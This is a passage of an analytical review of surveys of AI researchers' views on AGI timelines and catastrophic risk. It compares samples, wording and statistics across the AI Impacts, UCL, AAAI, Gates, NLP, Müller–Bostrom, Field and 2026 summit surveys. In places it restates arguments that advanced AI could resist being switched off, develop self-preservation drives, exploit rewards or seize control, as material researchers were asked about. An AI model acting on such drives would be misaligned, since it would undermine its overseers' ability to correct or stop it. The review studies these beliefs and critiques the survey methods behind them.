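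Respondents' worries also differed more by their beliefs about AGI than by where they worked. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who doubted that AGI was inevitable and 2% of those who expected it. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 1% of the doubters and 5% of those who expected AGI. The survey did not define AGI, so some of the disagreement may be about what the term means.

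In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 5% of respondents said "much slower" progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 16% said "much faster" progress would. Most of the rest preferred the current speed or something close to it. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

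### Why 3% and 5% don't conflict

O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. That figure is the share of researchers who worry about extinction, while the 5% in the AI Impacts results is the probability that the typical researcher gives it, so the two findings need not conflict.

The UCL and AI Impacts figures for existential risk can't be derived from each other, because the first is the share of researchers who name it as their main worry and the second is the median probability they give it. If 100 researchers all thought that AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with misinformation, every one of them might name misinformation as their main worry. The UCL figure would then be 0% and the AI Impacts median would be 5%. If instead three of the 100 were certain of extinction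 and the other 97 thought it impossible, the UCL figure would be 3% and the AI Impacts median would be 0%.

AI Impacts found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. This is its closest equivalent to the UCL figure, but the two measure different things, because a respondent can give several disasters a 10% chance but can name only one greatest worry.

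The UCL survey shows how much difference that restriction makes. When respondents could choose as many possible negative impacts as they liked from a list, 77% selected misinformation and fake news. When the same people had to name one thing, only 8.8% of the answers were about misinformation. The 3.4% for existential risk therefore doesn't show that the other 96.6% dismiss it.

Grace and colleagues had respondents rate their concern about eleven scenarios separately. Each scenario drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from more than 30% of respondents. One of them, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, ranked well below misinformation, which worried more researchers in both surveys.

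The open question is also a better guide to what researchers think about unprompted, because respondents had not been asked about extinction. An AI Impacts respondent, by contrast, may never have considered the chance of extinction before typing a number. But people can take a danger seriously without having it at the front of their minds, just as a homeowner who buys fire insurance might worry more about the mortgage.

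For the same reason, O'Donovan and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence could still worry most about what criminals will do with it. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the 51% who thought AGI inevitable. The answers do show that in mid-2024 most researchers, in both companies and universities, were most worried about a more immediate problem.

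### Which companies count as industry

Like the AI Impacts survey, the UCL survey has no separate category for frontier labs, so someone who works at one and someone who programs fruit-sorting machines would both count as industry.

The answers about hype suggest that many of the UCL survey's company researchers were more like Ines. People who doubted that AGI was inevitable were the most likely to worry about hype, and company researchers worried about it more than academics did. That makes more sense if many of them worked at ordinary companies whose managers and customers expect too much of AI than if most worked at places like OpenAI, where building AGI is the stated goal, although the survey didn't ask about this.

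An industry average could hide even a large difference between researchers at frontier labs and everyone else. If one in ten of the UCL survey's company researchers worked at a frontier lab, and 15% of those lab researchers put existential risk first, compared with 3% of everyone else, the industry figure would be 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 3%, or 4.2%. At most about 850 company researchers answered the question, which is too few to distinguish 4.2% reliably from academia's 3%, so industry and academia would appear to agree.

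A small group affects the AI Impacts medians even less. If a tenth of the industry respondents had given extinction a 50% chance, the industry median could still have been 5%. The close match between industry and academia is therefore useful evidence of views at the many companies that use AI, but very weak evidence of views at the few that train frontier models.

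## Research subfield as a predictor of views

People who train language models work on the part of AI that has changed most in recent years, while people who study robot hands or prove theorems about learning algorithms may see slower progress, so they could easily come to expect different things from AI. Studies since 2012 have found several such differences, but mostly between groups of a few dozen people or fewer, and other explanations, such as age or workplace, are hard to rule out.

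### The AAAI survey

The AAAI covers all of AI, including robotics, logic and planning, so its 2025 survey reached many people outside language modelling. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. That phrase covers more than language models, since robots that learn by trial and error are also a current approach, but it excludes new methods. Someone who expected a breakthrough within the year could therefore have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2030.

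The survey question about scaling did not measure views on danger. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the AAAI's report, criticised the "vast investments in scaling", according to TechSpot. He also co-chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety, which sets out the argument that highly capable systems would probably pursue goals people don't share and that people couldn't stop them. Doubts about scaling don't imply support for a halt. TechSpot reports that 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the survey's finding that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI.

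The AAAI describes its 475 respondents by workplace, region and student status, but not by subfield. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. The vast majority listed AI among their main fields of study, and some also listed subjects such as neuroscience, medicine or philosophy.

Respondents could also choose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). The percentages for the theme on AI agents fit a total of 167 people. The 76% therefore probably describes only those of the 475 who were interested enough in AGI to pick that theme. Even with 150 answers, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so most of the people who answered clearly doubted scaling, but those who skipped the theme may have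 felt differently.

The answers on reasoning give a better idea of what kind of researcher took part. Symbolic AI, which dominated the field for decades, works with explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. Of those who took the reasoning theme, 62% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning, and 25% put the share at three quarters or more. People who believe this have reason to doubt that larger neural networks will be enough. Among those who answered on AI agents, language models were the most common technique, but only 29% used them. Several complained in written comments that the field gives language models too much attention, which a team that trains them would be unlikely to say.

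The scepticism of the AAAI's members may not come from what they work on. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers from the four newly added venues, including the AAAI's own conference, gave almost the same date for HLMI as the other respondents. Two of the other additions, ICLR and JMLR, specialise in machine learning, so their answers could have hidden a larger gap at AAAI. But the result doesn't suggest that the wider AI community expects HLMI much later than machine learning researchers do.

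AI has advanced a great deal since the AAAI survey. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946. That counts against the belief that high-level reasoning has to be at least half symbolic, unless the model's unpublished design includes symbolic techniques. It has less bearing on the 76%, because bigger models explain only part of the progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. An AAAI respondent could have answered "unlikely" in 2025 because they expected better algorithms to contribute most of the growth.

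### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

Interviews can link a person's subfield to their opinions more directly. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for such links in 97 interviews with AI researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, from February and March 2022. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, 92 of the researchers were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were outside recommendations. Most were early in their careers, with a median age of about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. Sixty-six worked at universities, 21 at companies, and seven at both.

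Gates put two arguments to respondents. The first, the alignment problem, is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, with dangerous results. The second, about instrumental incentives, is that such systems would have reasons to keep people from switching them off, because they can't achieve their goals when off. Gates and a colleague, Maheen Shermohammed, then analysed the answers.

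Of the 97 interviewees, 55 called the first argument, about alignment, valid at some point in the conversation, 40 never did, and two gave no usable answer. Since 58 called it invalid at some point, at least 18 must have said both. Common objections were that engineers would test systems before releasing them, that they would solve alignment in the normal course of development, and that humans have alignment problems too. The interviewees were also divided on the second argument. Those who rejected it most often replied that designers would choose objectives that don't create such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the system.

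The analysts sorted interviewees into subfields twice, once from how they described their work and once from their websites and Google Scholar profiles. The two methods often disagreed. The table compares the shares who accepted the alignment argument.

| Subfield | Using interviewees' own descriptions | Using public profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Under 50% | Under 50% |
| Natural language processing | Under 50% | Under 50% |
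| Deep learning | Under 50% | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning | Over 60% | Not singled out |
| Safety and related topics | Over 60% | Over 80% |

Deep learning researchers, who work on neural networks with many layers, fall above or below the overall figure depending on how people are assigned to subfields. When the analysts used public profiles, the deep learning group had 26 people, so its 65% has a margin of error of about 20 points and is compatible with the 58% for all interviewees who gave an answer. Some groups were much smaller. Only two people described their work as long-term AI safety, so "100% of long-term safety researchers" in these data refers to two people.

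It is not well established that views on AI risk differ between research subfields, but there is a plausible reason they might. Reinforcement learning practitioners train systems by rewarding good results, and they often see those systems find unintended ways to collect the reward. The alignment argument may therefore sound more familiar to someone like Tomas, the invented university researcher who works in that subfield, than to Ines, whose vision software only has to tell a ripe pear from a bruised one.

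The interviewees' dates varied even more. Gates asked when there would be very general AI systems, perhaps able to replace every current human job, including a chief executive's. Three quarters (73 of 97) said at some point in the interview that this would happen, though many of them expected it to take more than 50 years. When the analysts assigned each person a single answer, 19 fell in the "under 50 years" group and 21 in the "won't happen" group. Under both ways of sorting, none of the 19 worked in natural language processing (NLP), which deals with human language, but the interviews took place before ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

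The timing makes this result striking, but it could easily be luck. If ten of the interviewees worked on NLP and subfield had no effect on anyone's answer, there would still be roughly a 10% chance that none of the ten were among the 19 who expected AGI within 50 years. With ten subfields of that size, the chance that at least one would have nobody in that group is about 60%, so a reader who searches the charts for a subfield that stands out will probably find one.

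Other features of the interviews also weaken the comparison. Gates adapted the questions to each conversation and sometimes skipped one if the person seemed uninterested. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, already knowing who had given them. Gates also presented the case for worrying about AI before asking for a reaction, and some people may have agreed out of politeness. However, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up five or six months later said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

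Gates was looking for people who might take up alignment research, and afterwards hoped to contact more researchers in reinforcement learning and inference and fewer in optimisation and computer vision. Those preferences partly reflect which skills are useful for alignment, so they don't rank subfields by how worried their researchers are. Gates also writes that the analyses by subfield "were chaotic and should not be trusted".

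University rank and citation record predicted people's reactions more clearly than subfield did. Interviewees at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people, and those who accepted them also had stronger citation records on average. Taken alone, the university result would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand tries, but Gates tested many relationships and did not correct for that.

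### What NLP researchers thought about scaling

A few months later, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* surveyed a much larger group of NLP specialists. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues collected answers from 327 people who had recently published at least twice at the subfield's main venues, which they estimated was about 5% of those who qualified. They also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement, which few other surveys of AI researchers have done.

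One survey statement was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% of the NLP researchers surveyed agreed, but on average they guessed that 47% would.

Talking to a few members of a subfield can give a misleading picture of what most of them think. A doctoral student in 2022 who constantly heard about ever larger language models could reasonably have assumed that most colleagues believed in scaling, and would have passed that mistake on to a journalist who asked about the mood of the field. The people with the most faith in scaling may also have been the most visible, because the largest models got the most attention.

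Doubting scaling again didn't mean dismissing AGI altogether. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, and 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That 36% is more than twice the share who believed in scaling, so at least half of the people in it must have doubted scaling or had no opinion on it.

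The survey and Gates's interviews both reached NLP researchers in the first half of 2022. The survey, with 327 respondents, found them divided about AGI, while the interviews, with only a handful, gave the impression that the subfield barely considered it. The two studies asked different questions, though, and someone can call a model a significant step towards AGI and still expect the last step to take a century.

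General-purpose language models have since taken over much of the work that NLP researchers used to build separate systems for, such as translation, summarising and answering questions. The 17% therefore looks too low now, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because developers have also changed how they train models, so scale alone doesn't explain the success, and the statement covered every important problem and the rest of the century. NLP researchers' opinions may have changed since ChatGPT's release.

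### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

An older study shows how much answers can depend on who is asked. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked all four when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and what the long-run effect on humanity would be.

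| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median 50% year | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

Attendees of the AGI conferences expected such machines ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did, and gave three times the probability to an extremely bad outcome. They also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome, 28% compared with 20%. Few people would travel to a conference on AGI if they thought it impossible or centuries away, so the gap probably has more to do with who attended than with what they learned in their work.

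The AGI group had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the answers. The median for the four groups combined was 2040, the same as the AGI group's and at least eight years earlier than any other group's. An article that gave 2040 as the opinion of "AI experts" would mostly be reporting the views of people at AGI conferences.

The other three groups gave similar dates, but each had only 26 to 43 people, so neither the similarities nor the differences mean much. Only 10% of the Greek association's members replied, so their 6% figure for an extremely bad outcome is a particularly weak guide to what the whole association believed.

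The respondents' views on which research would lead to high-level machine intelligence have held up less well than their predicted dates. When Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research might contribute most, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks. Neural networks had just begun to win image-recognition contests by a wide margin, and today's leading AI models are all built on them. Expertise in 2012 evidently did little to help respondents predict which subfield would succeed, and even less to help them predict the timing.

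### People who train large models and everyone else

The most important comparison today would be between people who train large models and specialists in vision, robotics, theory or symbolic methods. O'Donovan and colleagues could have made part of this comparison, because their thousands of respondents included authors of computer vision papers and language papers. They tested whether worries differed by gender, workplace, optimism, belief that AGI is inevitable and opinions about the public's understanding, but not by subfield. Field asked whether existing methods could produce AGI, but divided people by workplace and role.

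O'Donovan and colleagues draw on older research on other technologies suggesting that the people nearest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed, who see the successes but not the failed experiments. If this applies to AI, people who train language models should be less sure of what the models will do than people who read about them in the news. They conclude that their results support this theory. However, their main comparisons are between AI researchers and the British public, which can't show whether people who train language models are less certain than people who read about them in the news.

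A study comparing people who train the largest models with roboticists would have trouble separating the effect of subfield from that of workplace. Training the largest models takes more hardware than almost any university can afford, and the AAAI notes that universities aren't developing the leading ones. Nearly everyone who trains such a model therefore works at a large company, often with shares in it and access to its unreleased systems. If these people expect AGI sooner than roboticists at universities do, the reason could be their research, their employer, or the beliefs that led them to take the job.

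Comparing people who share a workplace but not a subfield, or the reverse, could show which better explains their views. These groups are small, but frontier labs employ some roboticists and theorists, and many academics study language models without training the largest ones. If roboticists at the labs gave timelines closer to those of their language-modelling colleagues than to those of university roboticists, workplace would be the better explanation. The opposite result would favour subfield.

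### Age, region and other confounds

The same problem affects every subfield, because subfields differ in who works in them. A new and fast-growing area will have more young researchers than an old one. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a reanalysis of the 2022 AI Impacts survey, found that people with up to five years' experience rated the risks from HLMI higher than more senior researchers did. Two subfields could therefore appear to hold different views only because their researchers have different levels of experience.

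Suppose that 60% of junior researchers and 40% of senior ones assign at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, whatever they work on. In a subfield where 70% of people are junior, 54% would give that answer. In one where only 30% are junior, 46% would. A survey would show an 8-point gap between the subfields even though research topic did not affect anyone's answer.

Region is harder to correct for, because its effect on risk estimates hasn't been stable. In the 2022 data, respondents who had been undergraduates in North America gave significantly higher probabilities that HLMI would turn out badly than those who had been undergraduates in Europe or Asia. A year later, those who had studied in Asia gave the higher median chance of extinction. Region's effect on timelines has been much steadier, so a subfield with many researchers from Asia would probably have shorter timelines for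 reasons unrelated to its subject.

Accounts of how workplace affected views in the 2022 data differ. According to the reanalysis, academics were more concerned about existential risk and industry researchers were more concerned about losing control of AI. Gates, working from the same charts, concluded that industry researchers were more worried about both. The two accounts may refer to different questions, but since they conflict, the difference between the groups is probably not large. In Gates's own interviews, neither age nor workplace had much effect on whether people accepted the arguments.

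The reanalysis also compared subfields, using charts that its author calls "quite rough". Gates sorted the respondents' specialities very quickly by hand, and the author kept only the first one for each person. A respondent who worked on both reinforcement learning and safety could therefore have been counted under either, depending on which they mentioned first.

Familiarity with AI risk could matter more than subfield. In the 2022 survey, respondents who had thought more about HLMI took existential risk more seriously. Gates's interviewees were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments if they had already heard of AI safety. Researchers in subfields where people often discuss these ideas may seem more worried for that reason, although people who were already worried may also have sought out such discussions or chosen the subfield because of them.

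None of these studies compares subfields while holding age, workplace and region constant, so the size of any independent effect of subfield is unknown. The best-supported difference is between people at AGI conferences and other researchers, and it largely reflects who chose to attend. For ordinary subfields such as vision and language, the evidence is too weak to justify adjusting a forecast by even a few years based on the forecaster's subfield.

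Researchers could run a better test with the existing kind of survey. They would need about 175 people in each of two subfields to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point difference between them, and more to also adjust for age and region. The 2023 survey received 2,704 answers to its question about long-run outcomes, which was probably enough to compare the biggest subfields but not to analyze separately the few people who train frontier models.

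## Safety researchers compared with other researchers

Safety researchers tend to be more worried about catastrophe than other practitioners. This is unsurprising, since few people would spend a career trying to prevent a disaster they thought impossible. The size of the difference is harder to establish because the surveys that single out safety researchers have used small samples, often recruited through the organisers' own networks.

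### Field's survey of 111 practitioners

The most direct comparison comes from Field's February 2025 survey, in which safety researchers, academics and industry staff rated the same statements. Field ran it during a fellowship at ERA:AI in Cambridge and emailed it to 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, about 100 were doctoral students in machine learning, and about 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Field also invited safety researchers who had taken part in the fellowship, and they made up most of the safety group. Anyone with a peer-reviewed paper or a year's postgraduate experience in a machine learning job could take part, so some of the experts surveyed were fairly junior. The survey received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%.

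Field took the survey's definition of AGI from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI. The definition's comparison to the best human scientists gave respondents a concrete benchmark without specifying what else such a system could do.

Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to worrying about AI from 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews with AI researchers. Field then turned the nine most common objections into statements for people to rate, with 5 meaning the strongest agreement.

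| Statement (shortened) | All who agree | Safety average | Academic average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
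| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

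Safety researchers differed most from the others on whether AI risks are overstated and whether people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. They differed much less on whether advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, arguably the most speculative claim in the table. Many academics and industry staff apparently accept that such drives could appear but still expect people to be able to switch the systems off. Of all the groups, industry staff most firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time.

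The groups also disagreed about technical progress. Safety researchers leaned towards thinking that existing methods can produce AGI, while academics and industry staff leaned against it, like the AAAI members who doubted scaling. People who think today's methods will never produce AGI have less reason to worry about its consequences, so the groups may disagree about danger partly because they disagree about timing.

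On average, safety researchers scored a full point higher than either of the other groups on the belief that AIs may deserve moral consideration. The averages therefore don't really support Field's description of this belief as one shared by groups that usually disagree.

### What seven safety researchers can show

Field gives the size of each group only as a percentage: 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. The chart is labelled as showing 111 respondents, but no whole number of people out of 111 comes to 9.3%. All four percentages fit a total of 86 people (57 academics, 14 industry staff, 8 safety researchers and 7 others). Since 87 people reached the last third of the survey, the other 25 respondents probably left before answering the question about their work.

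One of the eight safety researchers probably didn't rate the statements. All nine of the group's averages fit seven raters, and some, such as 1.57, are impossible with eight. By the same test, the academic averages fit 55 raters and the industry averages fit 14. Nothing in Field's appendix contradicts these counts.

A sample of seven safety researchers is enough to detect a very large difference. If their answers vary about as much as everyone else's, the 1.7-point gap between them and academics on "overstated" has a margin of error of just under one point. The gaps on the off switch, existing methods and the distance to AGI are also larger than chance would usually produce. The gaps on self-preservation drives and on whether technical researchers should be concerned could easily be due to chance.

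The way these seven people were recruited is a bigger problem than the small size of the group. Most came through one fellowship, which also supported the research, so they had probably read many of the same papers and discussed them with each other. Safety staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, who work alongside capabilities researchers and may see unreleased models, could well answer differently.

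The survey also had no category for capabilities researchers, so these averages can't be used to compare a lab's safety team with its capabilities team.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field's main conclusion is that experts' beliefs form two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who think the risks are overstated also tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that anyone can turn them off. They compare AI to other software and would like AGI to arrive soon. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. They are more likely to compare future AI to a new species and to be safety researchers.

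Respondents' views on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI were closely tied to when they wanted AGI built. They could choose "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or "as fast as possible". On the question about turning off AI, those who chose "soon" averaged 3.4 and those who chose "never" averaged 1.8. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while industry staff were more divided.

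Field's evidence for the clusters is a set of correlations between answers. The network diagram includes correlations as weak as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Such correlations could arise without two camps. If practitioners were spread along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed, with most near the middle, people at the relaxed end would still agree with all the "tool" statements and people at the alarmed end would still reject them.

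The academics seem to fall in the middle, averaging between 2.9 and 3.3 on all three "tool" statements, where 3 is neutral. An even split between two opposed camps would also produce an average near 3, so these results don't establish that individual academics hold middling views, but they do show that academics as a group don't belong to the "tool" cluster. Field's survey is good evidence that certain beliefs about AI risk tend to go together, but weaker evidence that people divide into distinct groups.

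### The 2026 summit survey

A later survey, in February 2026, covered a larger and more senior group. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on preventing human extinction and similar disasters, surveyed those due to attend. They described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in the field, and 59 of them allowed their answers to be published. Some worked on policy or ran organisations, so the survey covered people who set the field's priorities more than machine learning researchers.

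The median attendee put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Only about a tenth of the AI Impacts respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 25% or more.

Attendees also expected AGI soon. The median year by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, and 73% named 2035 or earlier. This survey differs from the AI Impacts survey in almost every respect, so the gaps between their results (a chance of catastrophe five times as high, and AGI 14 years earlier) are not a reliable measure of how far safety leaders differ from ordinary researchers.

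| | AI Impacts | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | February 2026 |
| Respondents | Authors at leading AI venues | Invited leaders and thinkers on existential risk |
| Disaster | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 |
| Median answer | 5% | 25% |
| Milestone | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines could do over 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people |
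| 50% year | 2047 | 2033 |

The summit's question about disaster didn't mention AI, so attendees could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in their answers. They also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One attendee put extinction below 10% and thought a permanent loss of control much more likely, but added that this might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on it.

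The comparison of dates depends even more on wording. Summit attendees gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. AI Impacts respondents who answered in that format expected a wait of 17 years, which implies about 2040 instead of 2047. But the summit defined AGI in terms of jobs, in wording close to the AI Impacts question about the full automation of labour, for which the 50% year was 2116. The gap between the two groups is therefore 7, 14 or 83 years, depending on which AI Impacts figure seems the fairest match. The summit's milestone is also easier to reach than either AI Impacts milestone, because it leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs.

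The surveys took place 28 months apart, during which AI improved a great deal. The AI Impacts date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so another shift of that size could account for nearly all of the 14-year gap. Timing explains the gap in risk less well, because the median chance that AI Impacts respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even as their dates moved. Differences in who took part therefore probably explain more of the gap in risk than of the gap in dates. All the groups in Field's survey answered the same questions, and those results also suggest a real difference in concern.

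#### Who was invited

Readers who commented on the published results objected to how the organisers had chosen the attendees. One wrote that the organisers had partly invited people who already shared ideas common around effective altruism, had them read memos by some of the most central figures, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in AI safety believe. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. An organiser agreed that the attendees had been selected in this way and thought it reasonable for a meeting on that subject. The organiser doubted that the memos had much effect, since many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading them.

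Another commenter listed several groups that might be missing, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, and people who share MIRI's more pessimistic outlook. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented. A third commenter said that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect AGI soon tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

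The objection suggests that safety researchers' views vary more than the survey implies, but it doesn't show that 25% is too high or too low for them as a whole, because some of the missing groups would raise the average risk estimate and others would lower it. Half of the attendees' 50% years fell between 2031 and 2036, a narrow range given that answers across the wider field differ by many decades. People who read the same forecasts and talk to each other may agree for that reason, even if the forecasts are wrong.

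Even this group disagreed about how to spend the field's resources. On average, attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems seizing control. That result came mostly from those whose 50% year was after 2032, while those with earlier years leaned towards spending more. Work on the danger of people using AI to seize power had much broader support, and 43 of the 59 wanted to expand it.

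### Earlier surveys of safety researchers

Two older surveys also found high concern and disagreement among safety researchers. In one, a MIRI employee sent two questions in May 2021 to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. The median respondent saw a 30% chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Answers ranged from about 2% to 96%.

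That question covers more than extinction. As one respondent complained, a future much better than the present could still count as "drastically less" valuable than the best possible one. The survey's organiser, who worked in the field, had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of such a loss through unsolved technical safety problems. On the survey's closest equivalent question, 11 of 19 did (58%). The organiser had overestimated how worried colleagues were, or at least how worried the ones who replied were.

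The other survey, from August 2020, went to 135 safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. Its organisers asked respondents to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. No explanation stood out, as the median probabilities for the five named scenarios, which included war, deliberate misuse and a takeover by a single superintelligent system, all lay between 10% and 12.5%, while "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. Every scenario had at least one respondent who thought it at least 70% likely. Most respondents (69%) had become less convinced by the superintelligence scenario since entering the field.

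### Familiarity and concern

Field suggests that experts outside safety research worry less because they don't know the arguments. Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Everyone knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, and nearly everyone knew something about logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The other six concepts were less familiar.

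| Concept | Meaning | Knew the name at most: everyone | Knew the name at most: academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
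| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model variables that depend on their neighbours | 41% | 44% |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. Field wrongly writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it.

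These ratings partly measure vocabulary. Academics made up about two thirds of the sample, so for the overall figure on empirical risk minimisation to reach 43%, roughly three quarters of the other respondents must have known little more than the name. Many of them probably use the idea every week without calling it that. Similarly, 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is the best-known example of instrumental convergence, but only 37% knew even a little about that term. At least one respondent in seven therefore accepted the example without knowing the term.

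Respondents who knew the safety concepts were somewhat more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated weakly (−0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, and the seven safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. Suppose they scored two points higher than everyone else on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale, and that familiarity was unrelated to opinion among the rest. The whole sample would still show a correlation close to −0.2, because those seven people were both very familiar with the term and very worried.

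The same weakness affects a more striking result. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. That 15% was probably three or four people out of 20 to 26, and the group very likely included all seven safety researchers. None of the seven can have agreed, because their average answer of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have answered 4 or higher. Without them, the share who agreed rises to a little over 20%. Fewer than 20 people are then left, so the remaining gap could be chance.

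#### Respondents who had thought more about the subject

The 2023 AI Impacts survey can test the link on many more people. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who said they had thought at least "a lot" about how smarter-than-human machines would affect society with those who had thought about it little or very little. When asked directly about the chance of extinction, the first group gave a median of 9% and the second gave 5%. On the 100-point question, both groups gave a median of 5 points to "extremely bad".

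The appendix table shows a much larger difference, with 71% of those who had thought more and 34% of those who had thought less giving an extremely bad outcome a chance of over 10%. But the table conflicts with both the 5% medians and the total for the whole survey. If both the table and the total were right, only about 3% of the roughly 970 people who had thought a moderate amount about the subject could have given such an outcome a 10% chance or more.

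The most likely cause is a mistake in the table. Among those who had thought more about the subject, it lists 41% as the share who gave over 10% to an extremely *good* outcome, and swapping that figure with the 71% removes most of the inconsistencies. The shares worried about an extremely bad outcome would then be 34% among people who had thought little about the subject, about 37% among those who had thought about it moderately, and 41% among those who had thought about it a lot. The seven-point difference is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but it is far smaller than the gap between Field's safety researchers and everyone else.

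#### Which comes first

The link between familiarity and concern has two obvious explanations. People who learn the arguments may find them convincing, in which case sceptics might change their minds if they read more. Or people who are already worried may seek out the arguments. Grace and colleagues raise the second possibility and say it isn't clear how to interpret their comparison. Field prefers the first, and suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it.

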